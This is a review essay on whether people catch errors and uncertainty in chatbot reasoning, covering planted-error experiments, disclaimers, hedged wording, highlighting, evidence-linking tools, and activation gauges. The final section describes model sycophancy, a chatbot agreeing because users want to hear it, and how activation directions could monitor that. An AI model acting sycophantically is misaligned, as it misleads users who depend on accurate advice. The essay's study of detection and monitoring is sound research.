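Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in reasoning about moral judgements. They took 400 scenarios, each a picture with a short description, and had GPT-4V reason step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Every scenario came in two versions, one with the verdict recorded in a public benchmark and one with the opposite verdict. The researchers left some chains sound and altered one important sentence in each of the others, in one of three ways:

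- for an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed over the gap
- for a contradiction, they rewrote it to conflict with another part of the chain
- for an invented detail, they added something that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Each of 800 online workers saw one chain of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

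| Chain | Flagged as faulty | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers were about half as good at telling omissions from sound chains as they were with the other two errors, as measured by d′ values calculated from the flagging rates.

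The false alarms would matter even more in ordinary use, where most reasoning is probably sound. If 5% of chains had an omission and readers flagged chains at the rates in the table, only about one in eight flagged chains would be faulty. The nurse would make seven or eight needless calls to the pharmacist for every useful one, and would still miss six omissions in ten.

Flagging also depended on the verdict. Readers flagged 4% of sound chains that ended in the benchmark's verdict and 27% of those that ended in the opposite one. The rates were 31% and 48% for chains with omissions, and 55% and 82% for chains with contradictions. Readers seem to have treated a verdict they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning. This is partly sensible, because a careful argument for a conclusion that most people reject probably has a weak premise. Some of the flags on sound chains may therefore be fair objections.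 But the same habit makes people less critical of reasoning that reaches the verdict they expected. A nurse who already thinks the two drugs are safe together is less likely to notice an omission in an argument for that conclusion.

### What the correlations show

In Park and colleagues' study, people's trust in the system was much more closely related to whether they agreed with its verdict than to whether they flagged an error. Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82, while flagging an error had a correlation of −0.45 with trust and −0.29 with agreement. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly together, −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about two thirds for agreement and trust but only a fifth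 for flagging and trust.

Park and colleagues describe agreement and trust as decoupled from scrutiny, which is stronger than their results support. Among people who saw a faulty chain, trust was much lower for those who flagged an error (an average rating of 1.99) than for those who missed it (3.12). Missed errors are the problem, because trust was then almost as high as after a sound chain (3.23). But 3.12 is still below the midpoint of the scale, so the paper's phrase "blind trust" is an exaggeration for this group.

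The correlations don't establish what caused what. Readers who agree with a verdict may look less carefully, or finding an error may make readers agree less. Disliking a verdict could also make readers both less likely to agree with it and more likely to find an error.

The paper is inconsistent about how often people missed an error and still gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. For omissions, the main text gives 27.5%, about twice the share for contradictions (14.5%) or invented details (13.0%). An appendix gives 42% for omissions with the benchmark's verdict and 35% with the opposite one, which can't average to 27.5%. Omissions have the highest rate in both places, but how high is uncertain.

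### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of each chain, using words such as "might" and "possibly" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in a confident one. Readers flagged 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

In the researchers' statistical model, confident wording has a coefficient of −0.49. The model works with the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that a reader flags a chain divided by the chance that they don't. Converting the coefficient gives

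exp(−0.49) ≈ 0.61,

so confident wording lowered the odds of flagging by about 39%. If readers flagged half of all chains in neutral wording, which is odds of 1, they would flag about 38% in confident wording. The raw rates changed less. A fall from 47.0% to 40.5% lowers the odds by about 23%, but that comparison makes no adjustment for the scenario, the type of error or the verdict, as the model does.

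Average trust was 2.70 with both neutral and confident wording, and agreement did not change significantly either. A developer who compared the two versions by asking users how much they trusted the system would have found no difference.

It is less clear that confident wording hides errors. Flagging rates average about 46% across the three tones and about 58% across the three kinds of faulty chain, so the tone figures appear to include sound chains as well. Confident wording may have made readers worse at telling faulty chains from sound ones, or it may only have made them less willing to flag any chain. Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for omissions, which is some evidence for the first explanation. In either case readers flag fewer faulty chains, and a developer could avoid this by removing words like "clearly" and "obviously", which add nothing to the argument.

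### Why omissions matter most for safety

Suppose the nurse asks whether a patient with knee pain can take ibuprofen, and the record she pastes in mentions an active stomach ulcer. The ulcer is a contraindication, meaning a reason not to give the drug, because ibuprofen could make it bleed. The chatbot shows this reasoning (again, an invented example):

1. The patient's pain comes from osteoarthritis of the knee.
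2. Ibuprofen relieves pain from osteoarthritis.
3. The patient is not allergic to ibuprofen.
4. The patient can therefore take ibuprofen.

The first three steps are true, and the fourth seems to follow. If the third step had been "The patient has no stomach problems", the nurse could have caught the error by checking the record. If the chatbot had written that an ulcer rules out ibuprofen and then recommended ibuprofen anyway, she could have caught the contradiction without looking anything up. She can catch the omission only if she remembers that ulcers matter. Most nurses would, but they would be less likely to remember a rare contraindication of an unfamiliar drug, which is the kind of thing they are most likely to ask a chatbot about.

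Some of the omissions that Park and colleagues planted were probably less serious than this. They point out that readers may have assumed a step was left out because it was obvious, as happens all the time in conversation. Some readers who flagged nothing may have filled the gap correctly, so the 39.4% could understate readers' ability to notice an omission that changes the answer.

Omissions also seem to be common. Park and colleagues collected reasoning chains from six models on 200 scenarios and used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in them. They report that omissions were the most frequent type, accounting for 56–68% of the chains. But a follow-up check found errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains, so the higher figures may be shares of the faulty chains alone. Even the 23% is doubtful, because an automatic judge with the same instructions flagged 20% of chains that people had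 confirmed to be sound. It would therefore flag nearly as many chains if all the reasoning were flawless.

According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences in a study of clinical notes written by language models. They found an omission rate of 3.45% and a rate of 1.47% for invented content. Notes are summaries rather than arguments, but readers have the same difficulty noticing omissions in both.

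### Would practitioners notice more?

Nurses and physicians know many contraindications, so they may find omissions that online workers would miss. *For the record*, a review of programs that draft clinical notes for practitioners to correct, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it also cites simulation studies in which serious errors persisted, and says omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

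Clinicians correcting a note of their own consultation can compare it with what they remember. The nurse has no such memory to check the ibuprofen reasoning against, so her task is probably harder.

Other medical research examines the advice itself. *IatroBench* (2026) tests models without readers, scoring from 0 to 4 the harm that omissions in their clinical answers could do. In one scenario about reducing harm, GPT-5.2 scored 4 while four of the other five models scored 1, so a second model's answer might sometimes reveal what the first left out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes a randomised study of whether AI tools help 101 generalist physicians with clinical cases, but it measures the potential for harm in the final recommendations. To measure how often practitioners find an omission, a study would need to plant omissions in displayed reasoning and count false alarms on sound versions.

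### Does a more structured layout help?

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for showing GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The 50 participants came from courses taught by the principal investigator. In the part of the study about errors, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. The errors were wrong calculations and false premises, and none were omissions.

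| Format | Noticed an error | Found the right step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Series of subquestions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
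| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

In every format, people noticed that something was wrong in more than nine out of ten faulty solutions, counting "I cannot determine" as noticing. The formats differed in how often people could say where the error was. The column for the right step, which Lim and colleagues call localisation, includes only people who named a step. If it included everyone who saw a faulty solution, plain text would score 87.5% and plan-then-solve 50%.

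The gap of nine correct answers between these two formats is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although there were 15 possible pairs of formats to compare. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% differ by only three people, which is too few to show that plans make readers see errors that aren't there.

Plan-then-solve may do badly because it states the same thing twice. If a wrong number is in both the plan and the calculation, a reader could reasonably point to either, but only one counts as correct. Errors in this format also seem to have been hard to interpret, since none of the 12 people who found the right step chose the right type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text.

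Chatbot users may not notice errors as often as these participants did. The participants saw the same problem six times, so they could spot an error by comparing a faulty version with a sound one. The solutions also averaged about four steps, far fewer than a typical reasoning trace. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users examined a trace that contained errors. Some complained that it was too long, and several couldn't connect its premises to its conclusions.

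The votes hardly support Lim and colleagues' claim that people prefer planning and decomposition to plain text, the format they say serves people better. When 50 people were asked which format was most helpful overall, 13 (26%) chose plan-then-solve, 11 (22%) chose plain text and 11 chose subquestions. A two-vote gap is no real difference, and on eight more specific questions plain text received the most votes in total, 91 compared with 87 for plan-then-solve. It also had the highest average ratings for ease of understanding and for willingness to rely on the reasoning.

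People said they were most likely to verify a solution when they saw only the direct answer, which should concern designers more than the preference votes. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify), the direct answer averaged 1.84, while the formats with visible reasoning averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that people asked fewer follow-up questions when an answer came with an explanation.

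Zhou and colleagues found that plain text was the worst format. Students identified the faulty step in 66.1% of cases with plain text and 85.2% with an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the next. Two other interactive formats, one with coloured steps and one resembling computer code, scored 79.3% and 80.1%. In one respect, this study tests layout better than Lim and colleagues' does, because every format presented the same underlying solution. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, which also changed the wording and length. However, Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, localisation and response time, which is almost certainly wrong for at least two of them.

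Both results may be explained by readers benefiting mainly from being able to compare each step with the question. All three interactive formats kept the question and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and used the same colour for each quantity throughout. A plan, by contrast, puts more text between the question and the calculation. Neither study tested this explanation directly. For a drug question, it would mean showing the relevant lines of the patient's record next to the step that uses them.

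### Stating what is missing

Colour and arrows can only organise what the model wrote. In the ibuprofen example, they would connect the osteoarthritis in the record to the first step and leave the ulcer unconnected, which the nurse might not notice. Automatic checking of the text has a similar limit. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built a tool that looks up each factual claim on the web and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises. The second ibuprofen step, that the drug relieves pain from osteoarthritis, should pass the fact check. The first and third steps are about one patient, so the tool would probably find no sources for them and flag them as factual errors. The nurse could then see warnings on two true steps and nothing about the ulcer. The logic program might flag the fourth step, but it could also flag any sound argument that leaves an obvious premise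 unstated.

A checker does better if it knows what kind of error to look for. Park and colleagues gave automatic judges three different instructions.

| Instruction to the judge | Omissions caught | Sound chains flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Look for any factual or logical error | 31% | 20% |
| Look for the three kinds of error, each with a definition | 79% | 20% |
| Check in particular for a missing premise | 90% | 50% |

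Defining the errors more than doubled the share of omissions the judge caught, without adding false alarms. When asked specifically about missing premises, the judge caught a few more but also flagged half of the sound chains. The human participants had received only the first, general question. They might also have found more omissions if given a definition, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

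A display could go further and name the considerations that the reasoning never mentions. Next to the ibuprofen recommendation, it might show:

- Allergy: considered in step 3
- Stomach ulcer: not considered
- Kidney disease: not considered

The nurse would then only have to recognise that the ulcer matters, which is easier than remembering it unprompted. The list should come from the drug's prescribing information, because a model that overlooked ulcers in its reasoning could overlook them again when listing its omissions. A second system that works only from the first one's output can't restore the missing fact either. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made nine omissions and four additions in simulated consultations. Two note-writing programs carried over six and seven of the omissions, but only one of the additions.

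The list would also produce false alarms. Most drugs have many contraindications, few of which apply to any one patient, and a nurse who sees "not considered" 15 times a day for conditions her patients don't have will stop reading the list. Software could limit the list to conditions in the patient's record, which would leave only the ulcer. That version would fail whenever the record was incomplete, and the nurse couldn't tell whether an empty list meant that the prescription was safe or that the record was missing something.

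## Which warnings and signs of doubt change what people do?

People can stop reading any warning, as the nurse might with a long list of contraindications. Chatbots already show simpler signs of doubt, such as a permanent notice that the model can make mistakes or a phrase like "I'm not sure". Such a cue is more informative when it appears much more often beside wrong answers than beside right ones.

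### Why a warning has to be selective

Suppose that 10 of every 100 answers the chatbot gives the nurse are wrong. The table compares three invented cues.

| Cue | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked | Share of marked answers that are wrong | Share of unmarked answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on every answer | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10 of 100 (10%) | – |
| Cue unrelated to errors | 3 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
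| Cue that tracks errors | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 8 of 26 (31%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |

If the nurse phones the pharmacist about every marked answer, the disclaimer leads to 100 calls and catches ten errors, while the second cue leads to 30 calls and catches three. Both cost her ten calls per error, the same as if she picked answers at random. With the third cue she makes 26 calls and catches eight errors, or about three calls per error. The general rule is

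odds that a marked answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers marked ÷ share of right answers marked).

The odds here start at 10 to 90. The third cue multiplies them by 80% ÷ 20% = 4, which gives 40 to 90, or a probability of 31%. The other two cues multiply the odds by 1.

Even the third cue leaves two wrong answers unmarked. If the nurse assumes that unmarked answers are correct, she may check those two less carefully than she would have with no cue.

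A cue with a multiplier of 1 can still help if it makes people examine the answer and they find something in it that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. A disclaimer on every answer can help only in this way.

### General disclaimers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of altering advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 people online and randomly assigned each to the plain advice or one of the altered versions. The first ended every answer with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The second highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning.

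Everyone answered two difficult problems from the law-school admission test and made two estimates of the number of beans in a jar. They did each task first alone and then with the advice. The researchers mixed good and bad advice, paid a small bonus for correct answers and asked people not to look anything up. The table covers the admission-test problems on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

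| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean people followed good and bad advice equally often. All three changes made people less likely to switch to wrong advice, by 12 to 19 percentage points. But highlighting also lowered switching to right advice by 14 points, and leaving out the answer lowered it by 8, though neither fall was statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04).

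Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, people solved 36.0% of the problems alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it.

The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared beside both right and wrong advice. It may have made people reread the argument more critically, although they spent only slightly longer on the advice than people who didn't see it. The result may also be due to chance, because the study used only two law-school problems and made many comparisons. Its p-values also seem to be one-sided, since the paper gives 0.5 for two equal rates, where a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test would raise the reported 0.04 to about 0.08. In the bean-jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio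 under any of the three definitions of reliance that Bo and colleagues tried.

Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that regular users may learn to ignore it, as people do with repeated false alarms.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that general warnings are among the easiest cues for an organisation to add to a chatbot, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, covers research relevant to chatbots that advise people on behalf of, for example, an airline or a hospital. In one study they describe, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the standard warning that it can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, interventions about sources made people more sceptical of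 AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims.

Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail, and that these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. This fits the arithmetic above. Suppose the chatbot is good at interactions involving liver enzymes but often misses drugs that add to each other's side effects. A warning that appeared only on questions about added side effects would mark a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The developer would first have to find this weakness, and would have to check again whenever the model changed.

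Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on the result. They point out that most studies record only the action, so when a warning fails, the studies don't show at which step it failed. People may not have noticed the warning, or they may have doubted the answer but had no time to check it.

### Hedged wording

A model's answer can also include expressions of doubt. Kim and others tested this early on, in a 2024 experiment separate from the later one with Theta. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people looked for medical information with an AI search engine whose wrong answers included uncertainty worded either in the first person or impersonally. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment as part of the evidence that signs of certainty affect overreliance.

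If people respond to hedges, the model needs to hedge when its answers are more likely to be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concludes that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, so people risk relying on wrong answers. However, the model's computation can contain useful information about uncertainty that is missing from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information readers miss.

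The researchers measured the model's own confidence in two ways. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each possible next token, including the letters A to D. The researchers rescaled the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1 and used the figure for the chosen letter. For trivia questions with short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Chatbot users don't normally see either number.

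In the first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered the trivia. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, so the researchers could compare the participants' confidence with the model's.

The first is calibration error. The researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

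calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers × difference between average confidence and share right).

Suppose someone gives half the answers a 90% chance of being right, and 70% of those are right. They give the other half a 60% chance, and 50% of those are right. Their calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

The second measure, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both measures are necessary because someone can have no calibration error and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. This happens, for example, if 55% of the answers are right and they give every answer a 55% chance of being right.

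| Model and measure | Model's confidence | Readers, usual explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

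Readers given the usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence predicted correctness fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration error came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had asked the models to write as if sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanations also came in three lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest had only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

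Readers were most confident when the model's wording was sure and least confident when it was unsure. Their confidence also rose with the length of the text, from the single sentence to the short explanation to the long one. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. This may help explain why people accepted more of Theta's answers, right and wrong, when it added a paragraph of reasons.

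### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The last column of the table shows what happened to readers' confidence when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so the two matched by chance for some answers. For this column, they analysed only those answers from their existing data. For example, for GPT-3.5 they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 0.65, "sure" explanations when it was above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" ones in between.

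Matched wording reduced the AUC gap between readers and the model by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM2 and 51% for GPT-4o. It reduced the gap in calibration error by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM2. For GPT-4o, readers' calibration error fell below the model's.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.649, which would close 37% of the gap. Some improvement therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain. On the other hand, participants saw many hedges that were unrelated to the model's confidence. People who used a system with matched wording every day might learn that its hedges reflect its confidence and pay more attention to them.

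The participants with multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers but did not make their own choices more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. They knew little about the subjects, so they could only replace a doubtful answer with a guess. Doubt is more useful to the nurse, who can phone someone who knows the answer.

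### Percentages

A developer could also show the model's confidence as a number. Steyvers and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest how much it could help. A reader who adopted the model's confidence exactly would have an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for readers who saw matched wording. Even then, in roughly one of every four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one would have the higher percentage.

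The developer would also need to correct the numbers before displaying them, because GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were overconfident on these questions. Asking the chatbot to state a percentage is simpler than reading one from its computation, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which asking gave less accurate figures.

A confidence score that is accurate on average can still mislead in an individual case. The heart-attack model that British clinicians examined was as confident in a wrong prediction as in a correct one. A single percentage is also hard to interpret beside a long answer. If the chatbot makes six claims about two drugs and displays 80%, the nurse can't tell whether the doubt concerns the dose, the interaction or a detail that makes no difference to her patient.

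### Highlighted uncertain passages

Highlighting is meant to show where the doubt lies. Bo and colleagues coloured a word pink if the logarithm of its probability was below −0.5 and red if it was below −1. These cut-offs correspond to probabilities of

exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37,

so a red word is one that the model had less than a 37% chance of choosing at that point.

A low probability can reflect a choice of words instead of doubt about a fact. Suppose the model could continue "The two drugs can be" with "combined", "taken together" or "used together", each with a probability of about a third. Whichever it chose would turn red, although all three mean the same thing. If the model gave a high probability to every word of a false statement about bleeding risk, that statement would have no colour. Participants knew the colours stood for uncertainty, but the researchers had not explained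 how they calculated it.

This may be why highlighting made people more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. On the law-school problems, people who saw highlighting followed both right and wrong advice less often than people given plain advice. On the bean jars, only 30% of them adopted a helpful estimate almost completely, compared with 47% of those given plain advice. At least on the law-school problems, people who saw highlighting also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people given plain advice did.

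A later experiment, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), found a more worrying effect. It compared uncertainty cues on single tokens, on "relations" (a coarser unit), and on the whole output. Token cues made people agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them detect errors. This may be because people assumed the unmarked words had been checked, just as the nurse might take a missing mark as clearance.

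The relation cues also led people to click on fewer links and make fewer web searches, and people reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. They may have used the cues as a substitute for checking. But cues on relations and on the whole output lowered people's confidence in their final answers, which might help if it led them to ask someone else.

Highlighting may work better when readers can look up the marked item. Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting reduced overreliance during information search. In their own study, participants who estimated the number of beans in a jar could not look up the answer.

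### Claims linked to evidence

Highlighting doubtful words gives the reader nothing to check them against. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets readers check answers about scientific papers against the papers' claims. A language model breaks the papers into individual claims in advance. When a user asks a question, the tool breaks the answer into claims too and matches them to those in the papers. It then shows which claims in the answer have no support in the papers and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out.

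The second feature lists claims that the chatbot's answer left out. If the nurse had such a tool for prescribing information, the list could include the line about bleeding risk, but only if the tool had extracted that line as a claim. In a test on abstracts in which people had marked the claims, the extraction step recovered 88% of them. It recovered 62% on a second dataset, but an older language model had written the reference claims for that dataset, so some of the misses may reflect poor references.

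Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration, which they did not know well. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an interface that linked sentences in the chatbot's answers to passages in the papers.

| | Linked passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
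| Reliance on the draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly lowered people's trust in the model, but they did not edit the drafts more heavily. They also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use. With linked passages, people who trusted the model more left more of the draft unchanged (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no correlation (0.06).

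The result for behaviour is less clear than the one for trust. Martin-Boyle and colleagues defined reliance as the similarity between the original draft and the edited one, so 0.75 means people changed about a quarter of the words, ignoring common ones like "the". A person who found and corrected the one false number in a draft would score almost 1, about the same as a person who read nothing. One participant asked questions to verify the chatbot's responses but made no edits, which counts as complete reliance. To find out whether PaperTrail helps people catch errors, the researchers would have to plant errors in the drafts and count how many of them people corrected. With 26 people, they could also have missed a moderate change in editing.

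Lack of time probably also mattered. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. Over half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The researchers also excluded 12 people who had completed the study, some because slow responses had kept them from using the information. A nurse on a busy ward would have even less time to compare claims. Plain links did change which answers people accepted in the Theta experiment, but each person there only had to accept or reject a single answer.

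### Answering first

A developer can make people think before they see the answer, instead of adding something to it. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this with "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people engage with a decision before they accept advice. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the decisions were about nutrition and some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. The features reduced overreliance, but Biswas and Lin note that cognitive forcing takes effort.

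Since then, researchers have often made people answer first to measure reliance, without testing what answering first does. Most experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did this, as did Bo and colleagues, who acknowledge that answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Their control group also answered first, so their study can't show how much it protects people.

It does show that deciding first gives only limited protection. People who had already worked through a law-school problem still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time when it differed from their own answer. Many of these switches only replaced one wrong answer with another, since most first answers were wrong. The hiring experiment, where people also decided first, had a similar result.

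Leaving out the final answer demands more effort from people and can make them less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. In the bean-jar task, the share of people who moved at all towards a harmful estimate fell from 85% to 57% when no number was stated, but the share who moved towards a helpful one also fell, from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first attempt. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort. A nurse in a hurry might also skip it.

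### Checking in real conversations

In ordinary use, nobody makes people answer first or pays them to be right. Biswas and Lin analysed users' replies to checkable answers in real conversations. In 28.7% of these replies, users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, they carried on without visibly questioning it.

Users reacted only slightly differently to hedged wording. Compared with carrying on, they were about 10% more likely to ask for support or confirmation when an answer expressed uncertainty, and about 4% more likely to dispute it. If the same number of users carried on in both cases, about 110 would check a hedged answer for every 100 who checked an unhedged one. When an answer suggested checking, both reactions were 23–24% more likely. The researchers adjusted for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and other factors, but the wording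 may still not have caused these differences. Models may hedge more on hard questions, which people would be more likely to query anyway.

People's goals predicted their replies slightly better than the features of the answer did, although neither predicted them well. Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. These conversations were more common when people had first asked for technical help than when they had started with a writing task. This may be partly because someone who asks for help with a computer problem can often try the answer at once and see that it fails.

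The 28.7% figure leaves out people who stopped replying and combines questions with objections, so it doesn't measure the share of users who check answers. A language model classified the replies, and although a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and objections it found, nobody measured how many it missed. The data also omit checks made outside the chat. If the nurse phoned the pharmacist and then asked the chatbot about something else, she would be counted as accepting the answer. The records also don't identify which answers were wrong, so they can't be used to tell whether hedges led people to question those answers rather than correct ones.

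## Can a display of the model's internal state warn users about its behaviour?

The nurse can see only what the chatbot writes. Suppose she says she has already told her patient that the two drugs are safe together, and the chatbot agrees. It may agree because the drugs are safe, or because it tends to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The wording could be the same in both cases. An activation display, such as a gauge based on the model's internal state, would usefully warn her if it rose when the chatbot was about to give a sycophantic answer and stayed low otherwise.

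### How a trait becomes a gauge

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In one of the models below, each list has 5,120 numbers. There is growing evidence that a trait such as sycophancy corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, so that activations lie further along that direction when the model shows more of the trait.

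Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, found such directions in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by a method called difference in means:

1. A second language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the chatbot to show the trait, and the other tells it to show the opposite.
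2. The chatbot answers 40 questions under each prompt, which gives 400 responses per trait.
3. A third model scores how strongly each response shows the trait, and the researchers discard responses that don't match their prompt.
4. Software averages the activations over each response and then over each group of responses. It subtracts the average for the opposite from the average for the trait, and the result is the trait's direction, *v*.

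When a user sends a message, the software takes the activation *a* at the message's last token, before the model has written any of its reply, and projects it onto the direction:

score = (*a* · *v*) ÷ (*v* · *v*).

The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up, as for attention scores.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two sycophantic responses have activations of (5, 6) and (5, 0), and two honest ones have (1, 4) and (1, −2). The averages are (5, 3) and (1, 1), so the direction *v* is their difference, (4, 2), and *v* · *v* is 16 + 4 = 20. If the nurse's message produces the activation (3, 1), the score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) ÷ 20 = 0.7.

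The nurse would not know how to interpret a score of 0.7, so the researchers rescale it. They simulate conversations using prompts that push each trait to its extremes, then divide positive scores by the highest score in the simulations and negative scores by the lowest. If the highest was 2, she would see "35% sycophantic". A negative score would appear under the opposite label, "honest".

The projection discards a lot of information, so a very different activation, (1, 5), also scores 0.7. The average honest response in the example, (1, 1), scores 0.3, and the gauge would show it as 15% sycophantic. The published formula has no step that places zero between the two groups, so the point where the label changes from "honest" to "sycophantic" depends on where the model's activations lie.

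### What a trained probe does differently

A linear probe also combines the numbers in an activation, but it learns how much weight to give each one from labelled examples. It then turns the weighted sum into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(weighted sum + constant))).

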